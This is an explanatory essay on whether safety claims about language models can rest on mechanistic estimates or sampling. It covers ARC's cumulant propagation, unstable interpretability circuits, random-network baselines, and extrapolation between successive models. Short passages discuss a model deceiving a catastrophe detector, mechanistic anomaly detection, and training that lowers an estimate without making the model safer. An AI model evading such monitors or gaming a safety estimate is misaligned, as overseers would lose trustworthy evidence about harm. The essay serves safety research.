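The recombination method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is the same kind of assumption as in the example with three conditions. Wu and Hilton transformed the activations so that the parts were uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is weaker than independence, and that the difference can bias the estimate. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it completely determines the square.

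The recombination method's poorer results don't refute the matching sampling principle, because the method analysed only the last layer and treated sampled activations as representative, which ARC's later rule forbids. Hilton adds that the two types of method aren't clearly distinct, since importance sampling also uses the network's internals to decide which inputs to favour. But he grants that ARC has not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers. After these experiments, ARC turned to much simpler networks.

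### Tracking distributions through a random network

Wu and colleagues studied how to estimate the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron (MLP), given its weights. An MLP alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights and applying a simple function to each result. The function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The *width*, n, is how many numbers each layer holds. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the average was over inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

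Their method, *cumulant propagation*, never runs the network on an input. Instead, it calculates how the whole distribution of inputs changes on its way through the layers. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

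1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with an approximating polynomial, and use it to estimate the new cumulants up to some chosen order K.
4. At the output, report the estimated mean.

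A very small network shows where the errors come from. Let the inputs be x and y, and let the first layer calculate 0.6x + 0.8y and 0.8x − 0.6y. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Suppose the next neuron subtracts one from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were normally distributed, the neuron's average output would be 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The difference isn't normal because both numbers are zero a quarter of the time. A correction for the fourth-order cumulant, which measures how heavy the tails are, lowers the estimate to 0.313.

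That is still a poor estimate, but this network is only two neurons wide. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions. These sums are close to normally distributed, so the corrections shrink quickly. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ when the width n is large. They had to take special care with cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, since those don't shrink as the network gets wider. When they left this out, the error stopped falling with width.

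### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

Running an MLP once takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about n/ε², which makes it faster by a factor of n. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows towards infinity.
- The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution.
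- The function between layers is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to other functions.
- The target precision is at least about what n² samples would give, or some 65,000 samples at a width of 256.

The theorem also concerns the average error over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any single network. And because it ignores constant factors, we can't use it to work out how wide a network must be before the method outperforms sampling.

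Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 wide, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers at the full width, the method usually needed 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same error, and in some cases over 100 times fewer. With two hidden layers, it needed about 1,000 times fewer. With eight, the advantage disappeared once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants, though in theory a wider network would restore it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

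To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computing, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until events were as rare as about one in 57 million.

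These results are the best evidence that analysing weights can measure rates that sampling misses. The probabilities are in the right range for the energy company, which wants to establish a rate of about one in a million. But the event is a number in an untrained network exceeding 3, and the method works because an untrained network has almost no structure to discover.

### From random networks to a safety claim

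Training breaks the assumption that makes cumulant propagation accurate. The method starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest departures from them. ARC explains that in a trained network, particular higher-order departures can matter much more. Model B's completion of database rows probably involves such a departure, since it depends on an account number, a surname and a comma appearing together. A method that tracked only means and covariances could miss it entirely.

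ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC has not worked out that step, and it concedes that good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks. In its June 2026 overview, ARC adds that its researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation an estimator can use. They have come closest with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. In November 2025 they reported substantial progress on these networks, but no solution.

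Even the base case is unfinished, because the method gets worse as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC and the competition website AIcrowd opened a contest to improve it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second round still used networks with random weights, 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, and accepted entries until 17 October. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods will win. A separate prize rewards ideas, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling. In late September, the newest research post on ARC's website was still the June overview.

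A safety claim also requires a description of the inputs, and nobody can write down a formula for what customers type. ARC would estimate the distribution of inputs from real examples and then calculate the model's behaviour on it mechanistically. It accepts sampling to estimate the inputs because nothing has shaped the world to look good to the model's overseers, as training may have done to the model.

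This is reasonable for ordinary customers but less so for attackers, who adapt to the model, as the people who learned to beat KataGo did. It also means we still need sampling to estimate part of the harm rate, however well we understand the mechanism. Analysing model B's weights might reveal how often it completes a database row with the true address, but we would need data about customers to know how often such a row appears in the input.

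ARC also wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. An estimate must be more reliable when used for training than when used only for measurement, because training can lower it either by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. An accuracy guarantee that holds only on average over random weights does not protect against the second outcome.

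Finally, the calculation needs an exact definition of catastrophe. In the experiments, it was defined as outputting a particular token or a number above 3. For a real model, ARC suggests a detector built from several copies of a capable language model that together investigate each output. The estimator would then have to analyse the detector's weights as well as the model's, and Hilton notes that it would have to handle long interactions in which a model runs other programs. A model more capable than the detector might still deceive it.

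As a remedy, ARC proposes explaining why outputs normally pass the detector, then flagging any output that passes for a different reason, a method it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC acknowledges that nobody has yet managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

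## Can the two kinds be told apart in practice?

ARC does not let its estimators assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, but very few others who study the inside of networks follow that rule. Most run a model on a few hundred prompts, look at what its components do, and conclude how it works in general. A sceptic could reply that this is just another statistical generalisation, about activations instead of answers. Strong evidence supports the sceptic's view, though it proves less than it first seems to.

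### Circuits that change with the sample

Researchers usually find a circuit with a program that scores each connection in the network by activation patching, or by a faster approximation of it. The program averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that this is statistical estimation, like polling a thousand voters to estimate the views of a country. A different sample of prompts might therefore give a different circuit.

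To find out how different, the researchers ran the search on three small language models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and three standard tasks. The models had to work out which person in a short story received something, choose a verb that agrees with its noun, or complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentioned. For each model and task, they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, at random and with replacement, so each new set repeated some prompts and left out others. This is *bootstrap resampling*, a common way to see how much a result depends on the sample. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased prompts.

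They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. They also measured how often a circuit on its own gave a different answer from the whole model.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap (Jaccard index) | How often the circuit and the model disagreed |
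|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections. The researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The search program's settings mattered even more than the prompts. On the year task, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, and another gave a circuit of 10. Their overlap of 0.086 implies only three shared connections. Yet the two circuits' outputs differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

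Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When the researchers measured the exact importance of connections in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's score varied between prompts by about half its average. With the faster approximations that most researchers use, the score varied by more than its average.

These results show that a circuit from a single search is an estimate and needs something like an error bar. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. But some of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations of the model. On the story and verb tasks, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, so overlap could be low even when the most important connections are stable and only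 minor ones vary.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found such a core. They used a copying task in which the model should produce "D" after seeing "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixture as a control. They ran the circuit search three times for each of these five conditions on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, so the models appeared to have one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

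The researchers tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Connections found in only one band generally helped with the others too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this. The main experiment could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points, and it did not look for differences between individual features inside a component.

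So two different lists of connections can describe either the same mechanism or different ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one version of a task may work badly on another version, which suggests that the model handles some examples differently from others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole layers and attention heads stay much the same across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to the task but vary from one example to the next. If a researcher reports only one circuit, readers cannot tell which of these situations applies.

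### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its "dead salmon" is a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question, because its weights are random. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of such networks from probes, from maps of which parts of an input matter most, and from methods that test causes by intervention. The paper therefore proposes a test:

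1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Apply the same method to every copy.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, a trained network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine copies do at least as well, the p-value is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result could easily be an accident.

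The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes trained on the activations of any layer for 1,000 sentences from film reviews could tell positive sentences from negative ones much better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test.

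A third experiment tested whether a small model, Pythia-160M, represents where places are. This time the random copies kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text as it enters the network. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training the layers had added some geographical structure, but much of what the probe read was already in the embeddings.

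Probes can succeed on random networks because random layers scramble a sentence without erasing it. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. The user then credits the network with a distinction that the probe learned. The probe can still be useful. If the energy company only wants an alarm that goes off before a disclosure, it can measure how often the alarm is right.

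The random-network test is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. Passing it shows that a trained network has learned something relevant, but not which of several explanations of that network is correct.

### Several explanations of one trained network

Larger samples would reduce the variation between circuits, but they would not help if two incompatible explanations fit all the evidence a method could ever collect. This problem is a failure of *identifiability*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for it in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main illustration is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

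They found many smaller circuits inside this network that gave the right answer every time. For any one circuit, there were several consistent accounts of what its neurons computed. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, even when the researchers changed the neurons' values. More than one algorithm can fit because "exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

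Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail and the purpose of the explanation fixed, so their rival accounts cannot be reconciled by a more abstract description like the one that fitted both the Clock and Pizza networks. However, they studied toy networks, and a network that computes "exclusive or" has only four inputs on which explanations could disagree.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of the problem. One is *underspecification*, where the observations fit several explanations, of which perhaps only one is true of the network. For example, the company's 1,000 harmless conversations could have come from either model A or model B. Probes have the same weakness, because many classifiers can fit the same activations. The main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by using only very simple probes.

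In *overdetermination*, the network really does contain several pathways, and each is enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that delete or replace components. The paper gives a minimal example. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking that the output still equals X. All three circuits below pass. But they make different predictions about what happens if X is 0 and the researcher forces one part to 1:

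| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 1 | 1 |

Forcing the parts to 1 helps identify the full circuit, because only the circuit with both parts predicts the network's outputs correctly. Choosing the smallest circuit that passes doesn't help, since A and B are tied for smallest. If A and B were two pathways by which model B completes database rows, an engineer who found and removed only A would see the disclosures continue.

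We know which intervention to try in this example. But in a large network, a second pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and the paper describes finding the right interventions as an open problem.

Redundancy of this kind also occurs in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. While a model answered, Yavuz overwrote 12 of its neurons with the values they take when the model answers the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the correct one ("Paris"), which never happened when Yavuz overwrote 12 random neurons instead.

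Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In most cases, a handful of neurons was enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, the 12 included two groups with no neuron in common that could each change it, so neither group is the only mechanism.

### Leuridan, Craver and Kaiser on regularities

A purely philosophical argument could support the sceptic. If mechanisms consist of regularities, a mechanistic generalisation may seem to be only a statistical one with more detail. The premise comes from Leuridan (2010), *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?* Leuridan's regularities don't have to be universal, as long as they have some *stability*, meaning that they hold under a range of conditions, and some *strength*, meaning that the outcome follows with some probability.

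Leuridan argues that mechanisms depend on such regularities at two levels. A mechanism as a whole has to produce some stable behaviour, or scientists could not apply what they learn about it to new cases. Its parts must also behave regularly, because if every part acted at random, independently of the other parts and of its own past, the whole would be very unlikely to behave stably.

According to Leuridan, regularities do not depend on mechanisms in turn. There could be basic regularities with no mechanism beneath them, and scientists can establish a causal regularity without knowing its mechanism. For example, if they randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, the two groups will tend to be alike in every other respect, including respects nobody has thought of. Leuridan thinks it must be possible to know a regularity without knowing its mechanism, because to know a mechanism, we have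 to know how its parts regularly behave. If that required us to know the mechanism inside each part, we would face an endless regress.

Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that nobody who emphasises mechanisms denies that scientists look for regularities. They consider Leuridan's first claim true by definition, because Leuridan counts only systems with stable behaviour as mechanisms. A chain of events that happens once, such as the one that brought a disease to a particular country, can also have a mechanism. They reject the second claim because parts that behave at random could produce a regular pattern by chance, however improbably.

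Their more important objection is that regularities are evidence for a causal structure, not the structure itself. Suppose neuron A makes neuron C fire half the time, neuron B does the same, and C never fires on its own. If all three fire, A may have caused C to fire, or B may have, or both. The regularities are the same in each case, so something else must distinguish the cases.

Craver and Kaiser argue that calling a regularity stable only asserts that it will hold elsewhere, without explaining why or helping anyone judge where. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who studied inheritance in fruit flies, expected his results to apply to other species because he thought their chromosomes worked similarly. Craver and Kaiser recommend a method from the philosopher Daniel Steel, which is to compare the mechanism in the studied case with the one in the new case at the stages where they are most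 likely to differ, and to extrapolate with more confidence if they match there.

Even random assignment requires some knowledge of causes. In one of their examples, a survey of homelessness chooses street addresses at random and so misses the people it is supposed to count. The energy company would make the same kind of mistake if it sampled conversations at random from a log that left out every message containing customer data.

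Leuridan's side of this dispute matters more for safety claims, because they are about future uses and a mechanism that worked only once would not support them. This doesn't make the two kinds of generalisation the same. Leuridan accepts that mechanistic explanations, where we have them, are generally better than others, because they often tell us more about what would have happened if things had been different. Andersen (2011), in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, calls regularities "what laws describe and what mechanisms explain". Someone can therefore agree that model B's parts must work the same way each time and still learn more from knowing the parts than from counting disclosures.

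### Why the distinction is still useful

The sceptic is right that researchers estimate mechanisms from samples, but that concerns their evidence, not the content of their claims. The claim "these connections complete database rows" implies that cutting them will stop the disclosures, while "one conversation in 170,000 contains a disclosure" doesn't imply anything about the effect of a cut. Resampling the prompts may show that the engineers have weak evidence for the first claim, or even that they have picked the wrong connections, but the claim would still be about a mechanism rather than a frequency.

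Networks are also unusually easy to experiment on. An engineer can set any activation to any value, rerun exactly the same input, and make randomised copies of the network for comparison, whereas a biologist can rarely set one molecule in a living cell to a chosen value and leave the rest alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this access as a reason for optimism, despite listing many failures in the field. Researchers can often settle a dispute between two proposed mechanisms by finding an intervention for which the two would produce different results, as in the example with A and B. But they still have to think of that intervention, and a large model has an enormous number of possible ones.

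Invariance comes in degrees, so the distinction doesn't need a sharp boundary. A claim may hold when we reword a prompt but fail when we translate it, or hold for one way of disabling a neuron but not another. We can report the conditions under which a claim holds without deciding whether to call it mechanistic.

Statistical claims have one clear advantage, which is that a question such as how often a model passes a test on inputs of a given kind has a single correct answer, and more trials will bring us closer to it. The question of which circuit produces a behaviour may have several answers or none, depending on what we count as a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally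 well, it asks researchers to report them all.

### Four examples

In the following table, the rows show where the researchers took their measurements, and the columns show what they claim on that basis.

| | Statistical: what to expect, and how often | Mechanistic: what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | *Benchmark pass rate.* "The model disclosed no address in 1,000 conversations." | *Controlled prompt experiment.* "Adding the start of a database row makes the model disclose an address." |
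| **Internals** | *Probe reading.* "When this probe fires, a disclosure follows nine times in ten." | *Circuit tested by intervention.* "These neurons complete the row, and disabling them prevents it." |

Suppose the company runs the controlled prompt experiment with 200 ordinary questions, picking 100 at random and pasting the beginning of a database row into each. Model B discloses an address in about 30 of these and in none of the others. Because the company assigned the rows at random, it can conclude that they cause the disclosures without looking inside the model.

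This example fits the mechanistic column only loosely. The experiment establishes a cause but identifies none of the parts that connect it to the effect. The engineers can test a mechanism by proposing one and varying the prompt accordingly. If they think B has learned the format of the records, they can change the order of the fields, invent a surname or leave out the comma. Each change tests a different idea of what B responds to, though several internal mechanisms might respond to the same features of the prompt.

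An intervention on a circuit can also mislead. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. When he set 12 chosen neurons to zero, the model's preference for the correct answer, measured as the gap between the two answers' scores, shrank by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. The result held when the questions were reworded, and zeroing the same chosen neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions. Most readers would conclude that these neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

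Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those they had taken on other questions about capitals. Almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same whatever the question was. The neurons apparently supply a constant signal that the model needs in order to answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. Both experiments were sound, but only the second tests whether the neurons carry the answer's content. The first supports the claim that zeroing them weakens the answer.

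### Scaling laws

Some statistical regularities are more dependable than most mechanistic claims. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's average error in predicting text, its loss, to the resources used in training. In its simplest form,

loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 11%, because 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is 0.89. Developers train a series of small models, fit the curve and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model before they pay for it. Curves of this kind have held over many powers of ten.

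Researchers disagree about why prediction error falls along a regular curve as language models get larger. One proposal is that a larger network divides the space of possible texts more finely, so the slope of the curve depends on how many dimensions the texts vary in. Another is that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and larger networks learn rarer ones, so the slope depends on how quickly the skills become rare. Both explanations can produce the same curve, but they differ on which changes to the training text would alter it.

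A scaling law doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. Researchers choose how much computing to use, so the law describes the effect of an intervention, not just a correlation, but it doesn't identify the parts of a mechanism. The ideal gas law is similar, and Leuridan cites Woodward's view that such a law can help explain an event without describing any mechanism. Siegel and Craver argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that some laws of this type are explanatory and others aren't, and that a theory of mechanisms can distinguish them.

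The same regularity may have different mechanisms in different systems. Leuridan observes that ants, bees and wasps all divide labour within their colonies, but through a different mechanism in each. Networks of different designs might likewise follow similar loss curves for different reasons. A developer who only wants to forecast the loss can ignore this, as long as the next model resembles the earlier ones.

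But a forecast of the average loss is not a safety claim, because the company could forecast model B's loss almost perfectly and still have no idea how often the model will disclose an address. A model with a lower loss is better at continuing text, and may therefore be better at completing database rows.

### Three questions to ask about a claim

Neither the method nor where the measurement was taken settles whether a claim is mechanistic or statistical, so it is more useful to ask three questions about the claim.

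One way to tell the two kinds apart is to check what the researchers varied. Researchers who only drew different cases from the same source have evidence about a frequency, no matter how deep inside the network they measured it. To get evidence about a cause, they need to change one feature of the prompt or one group of activations and leave the rest alone. The exact change also matters. For example, setting Yavuz's neurons to zero gave the opposite impression from swapping their values.

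*What does the claim predict about an untried change?* Suppose the energy company plans to let customers paste in tables with tabs instead of commas between the fields. The company's pass rate can't be used to predict the result, because it comes from conversations without such tables. The prompt experiment with ordinary rows is a reason to worry but doesn't show whether the comma matters. An account of the model's parts can provide a prediction. If the relevant neurons respond to an account number followed by a surname, whatever separates them, model B will complete the new tables too, but if they respond to the comma, it won't. The engineers can test this prediction before they release the feature.

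*When would the claim fail?* The pass rate may stop holding whenever the mix of conversations changes, but it does not show which changes matter. The engineers' claim that disabling certain neurons prevents disclosures would fail if the model had a second pathway to disclosure, if further training made other neurons responsible, or if customers used a format that activates different neurons. The engineers can therefore look for a second pathway now and repeat the experiment after each update.

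## Do findings about one model hold for the next?

Developers replace their models every few months, so they often want to apply a finding about one model to another. Suppose the energy company's engineers show that certain neurons complete database rows in model B, and that disabling those neurons stops the disclosures. The company then trains a larger model, C, on the same records. It would like to disable the corresponding neurons in C and release it, but nobody yet knows whether C has any.

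Biologists have the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel analysed it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and much of his analysis applies to AI models.

### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this would make extrapolation easier to justify the less we know about two systems, because we would know of fewer differences between them. The policy also gives no guidance once somebody finds a difference.

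Extrapolating only when the same mechanism operates in both systems seems better, but it leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that two systems are alike in the relevant respects, we seem to need the knowledge we hoped to extrapolate. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the circle with a mechanism of the form X → Z → Y. In model B, X could be the beginning of a row in the prompt, Z the activity of the row-completing neurons, and Y the disclosure. To confirm that C has the same mechanism, the engineers must show that, in C, X produces Z and Z produces Y. But then they already know that X leads to Y in C, without needing their findings about B.

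The circle is less of an obstacle for AI than for medicine, because the engineers can paste rows into C as soon as it exists, whereas medical researchers may not feed people a suspected poison to see what happens. If a harm is safe and easy to provoke, the engineers should test for it. The circle matters when C is still a plan, when the person judging it has no access to it, or when the harm is too rare to appear in tests. Many safety claims have to be made under these conditions.

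### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Craver and Kaiser recommend Steel's remedy, *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the mechanism in the system they can study freely, then check the other system only at the stages where an important difference is most likely. If several of those stages feed into a later one, comparing only the later stage may be enough. Khosrowi calls this later stage a bottleneck, meaning a stage close to the outcome that any effect must pass through. If a change at the start of the process still shows up at the bottleneck, the stages in between must be working, even if nobody has examined them.

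Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces on spoiled food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People who had consumed aflatoxins developed liver cancer more often than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease. A controlled trial on people would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether people resemble rats or mice in this respect.

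They looked at how the body processes the poison, because this often determines whether a chemical causes cancer. The liver does it in two phases:

| | Rats | Mice | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase: chemical change to the aflatoxin | Similar in all three | Similar, but faster | Similar in all three |
| Second phase: detoxification | Much less effective | Extremely effective | Much less effective |
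| Evidence on cancer | Experiments show that aflatoxins cause it | Experiments found no such effect | Exposed people get it more often |

Mice are less vulnerable than rats because of the second phase, in which people resemble rats. A comparison of only the first phase might have suggested that mice were at least as vulnerable. Later in the process, the altered aflatoxin binds to DNA in the livers of living rats, and the affected cells have unusually many mutations of one kind. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells they had exposed in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

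Trott notes that the human cells in this comparison were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so a difference between them might come from the dish and not from the species. The human cells had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than the rat cells, which Steel takes to suggest that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in people. To check this inference, researchers would also need to examine rat cells in a dish.

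Khosrowi adds that the conclusion had support beyond process tracing. Studies of human populations had already found that the link between aflatoxins and liver cancer persisted after controlling for hepatitis B. Some philosophers also doubt that the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

Even when the comparison succeeds, Steel's method is meant to establish only whether one thing causes another in the new system, not how strongly. Two systems can share a mechanism but differ in its parameters, the numbers that determine the size of each effect. Suppose C completes rows by the same mechanism as B but gives the true address 60% of the time instead of 30%. Its harm rate would then be twelve disclosures per million conversations instead of six. The company could correctly infer from B that C will disclose addresses, but it would still have to measure how often.

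### Licensing and blocking an extrapolation

Evidence about mechanisms may be better at showing that an extrapolation is unjustified than at justifying one, as Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*. To justify an extrapolation, researchers must check all or most of the stages at which the mechanisms in the two systems might differ, but they need only one relevant difference to show that it is unjustified. Someone who knows very little about how mice and people process a chemical may still discover one stage where the two species differ.

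The bottleneck shortcut is less useful than it seems, because it works only if no path bypasses the bottleneck and every earlier stage leaves a distinctive mark on it. Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that researchers often know too little about a mechanism to confirm either condition. The first condition is doubtful for language models, since Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer.

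Another danger is *masking*, in which an unknown second mechanism changes the outcome. In a military unit with fixed meals, extra exercise leads to weight loss. People who choose their own meals burn the extra calories in the same way, but exercise also increases their appetite, and they may eat enough to cancel the effect. Someone who compared only how the two groups burn calories would wrongly expect both to lose weight. An unknown mechanism is much less likely to overturn the conclusion that a finding does not carry over, because it would have to compensate almost exactly for the difference researchers found.

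Pérez-González and Iranzo also compare the track records of the two uses. They find examples of blocked extrapolations in medicine, public policy and drug approval, where the European Medicines Agency refused to authorise abaloparatide. Their successful positive cases come from animal research, such as the inference from rabbits to humans that a high-cholesterol diet damages the arteries. Steel looked for a positive case in the social sciences and admitted he could not find one.

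This asymmetry is real, but knowing that we can't extrapolate from one model to the next doesn't tell us whether the next one is safe. If the engineers discover that C stores customer records differently from B, they can no longer rely on their findings about B to judge C, but they haven't shown whether C is safe or dangerous.

The positive use is also more promising in AI than in medicine. Pérez-González and Iranzo accept that statistical evidence from the new system can reveal masking, because it measures the net effect of everything at work there. They object that researchers extrapolate precisely when they can't get such evidence, but the company can get it once C exists. The engineers can disable the neurons that seem to match those in B, then paste in a few hundred rows. If C still discloses addresses, they have missed a pathway. A partial comparison of mechanisms and a small behavioural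 test can therefore support each other, though the test will miss any pathway that these rows don't activate.

Neither is possible before C exists. Khosrowi separates *attributive* extrapolation, which is about the causes of effects already observed, from *predictive* extrapolation, which is about what will happen when somebody does something new. The aflatoxin case was attributive. Khosrowi's example of the predictive kind is a programme that gives away mosquito nets. The nets reduced malaria in one population because people hung them up properly. In a second population nobody has received a net, so no survey of past behaviour there can show whether people will hang the nets up or fish with them. Researchers can still study parts of the mechanism, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking people what they would do with a net.

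Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it was meant to act on. In a Malaysian village, a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everybody gained. But the farmers had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, so landowners began renting harvesting machines instead of hiring labourers, and the poorest villagers lost wages. An account of the village economy could have been correct before the project and wrong afterwards because of it. Updating a model carries the same risk. If the company retrains B to refuse pasted rows, its account of B's neurons describes the network before retraining, and the new training may have moved the behaviour elsewhere in the network.

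### What two models can have in common

To predict anything about a model that nobody has trained yet, engineers must rely on features that stay the same from one training run to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which features these are. He proposes five senses in which two models may share a mechanism. Each would tell the energy company something different about C:

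| Sense | What the two models share | What it would help predict about C |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Both have components that do the same job | Some part of C completes rows |
| Positional | The components are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Where to look for that part |
| Developmental | The components form at a similar point in training | When to start checking for it |
| Relational | The components interact with other components in the same way | Which other parts it works with |
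| Configurational | The components' weights or activations form a similar geometric pattern | What pattern to search for |

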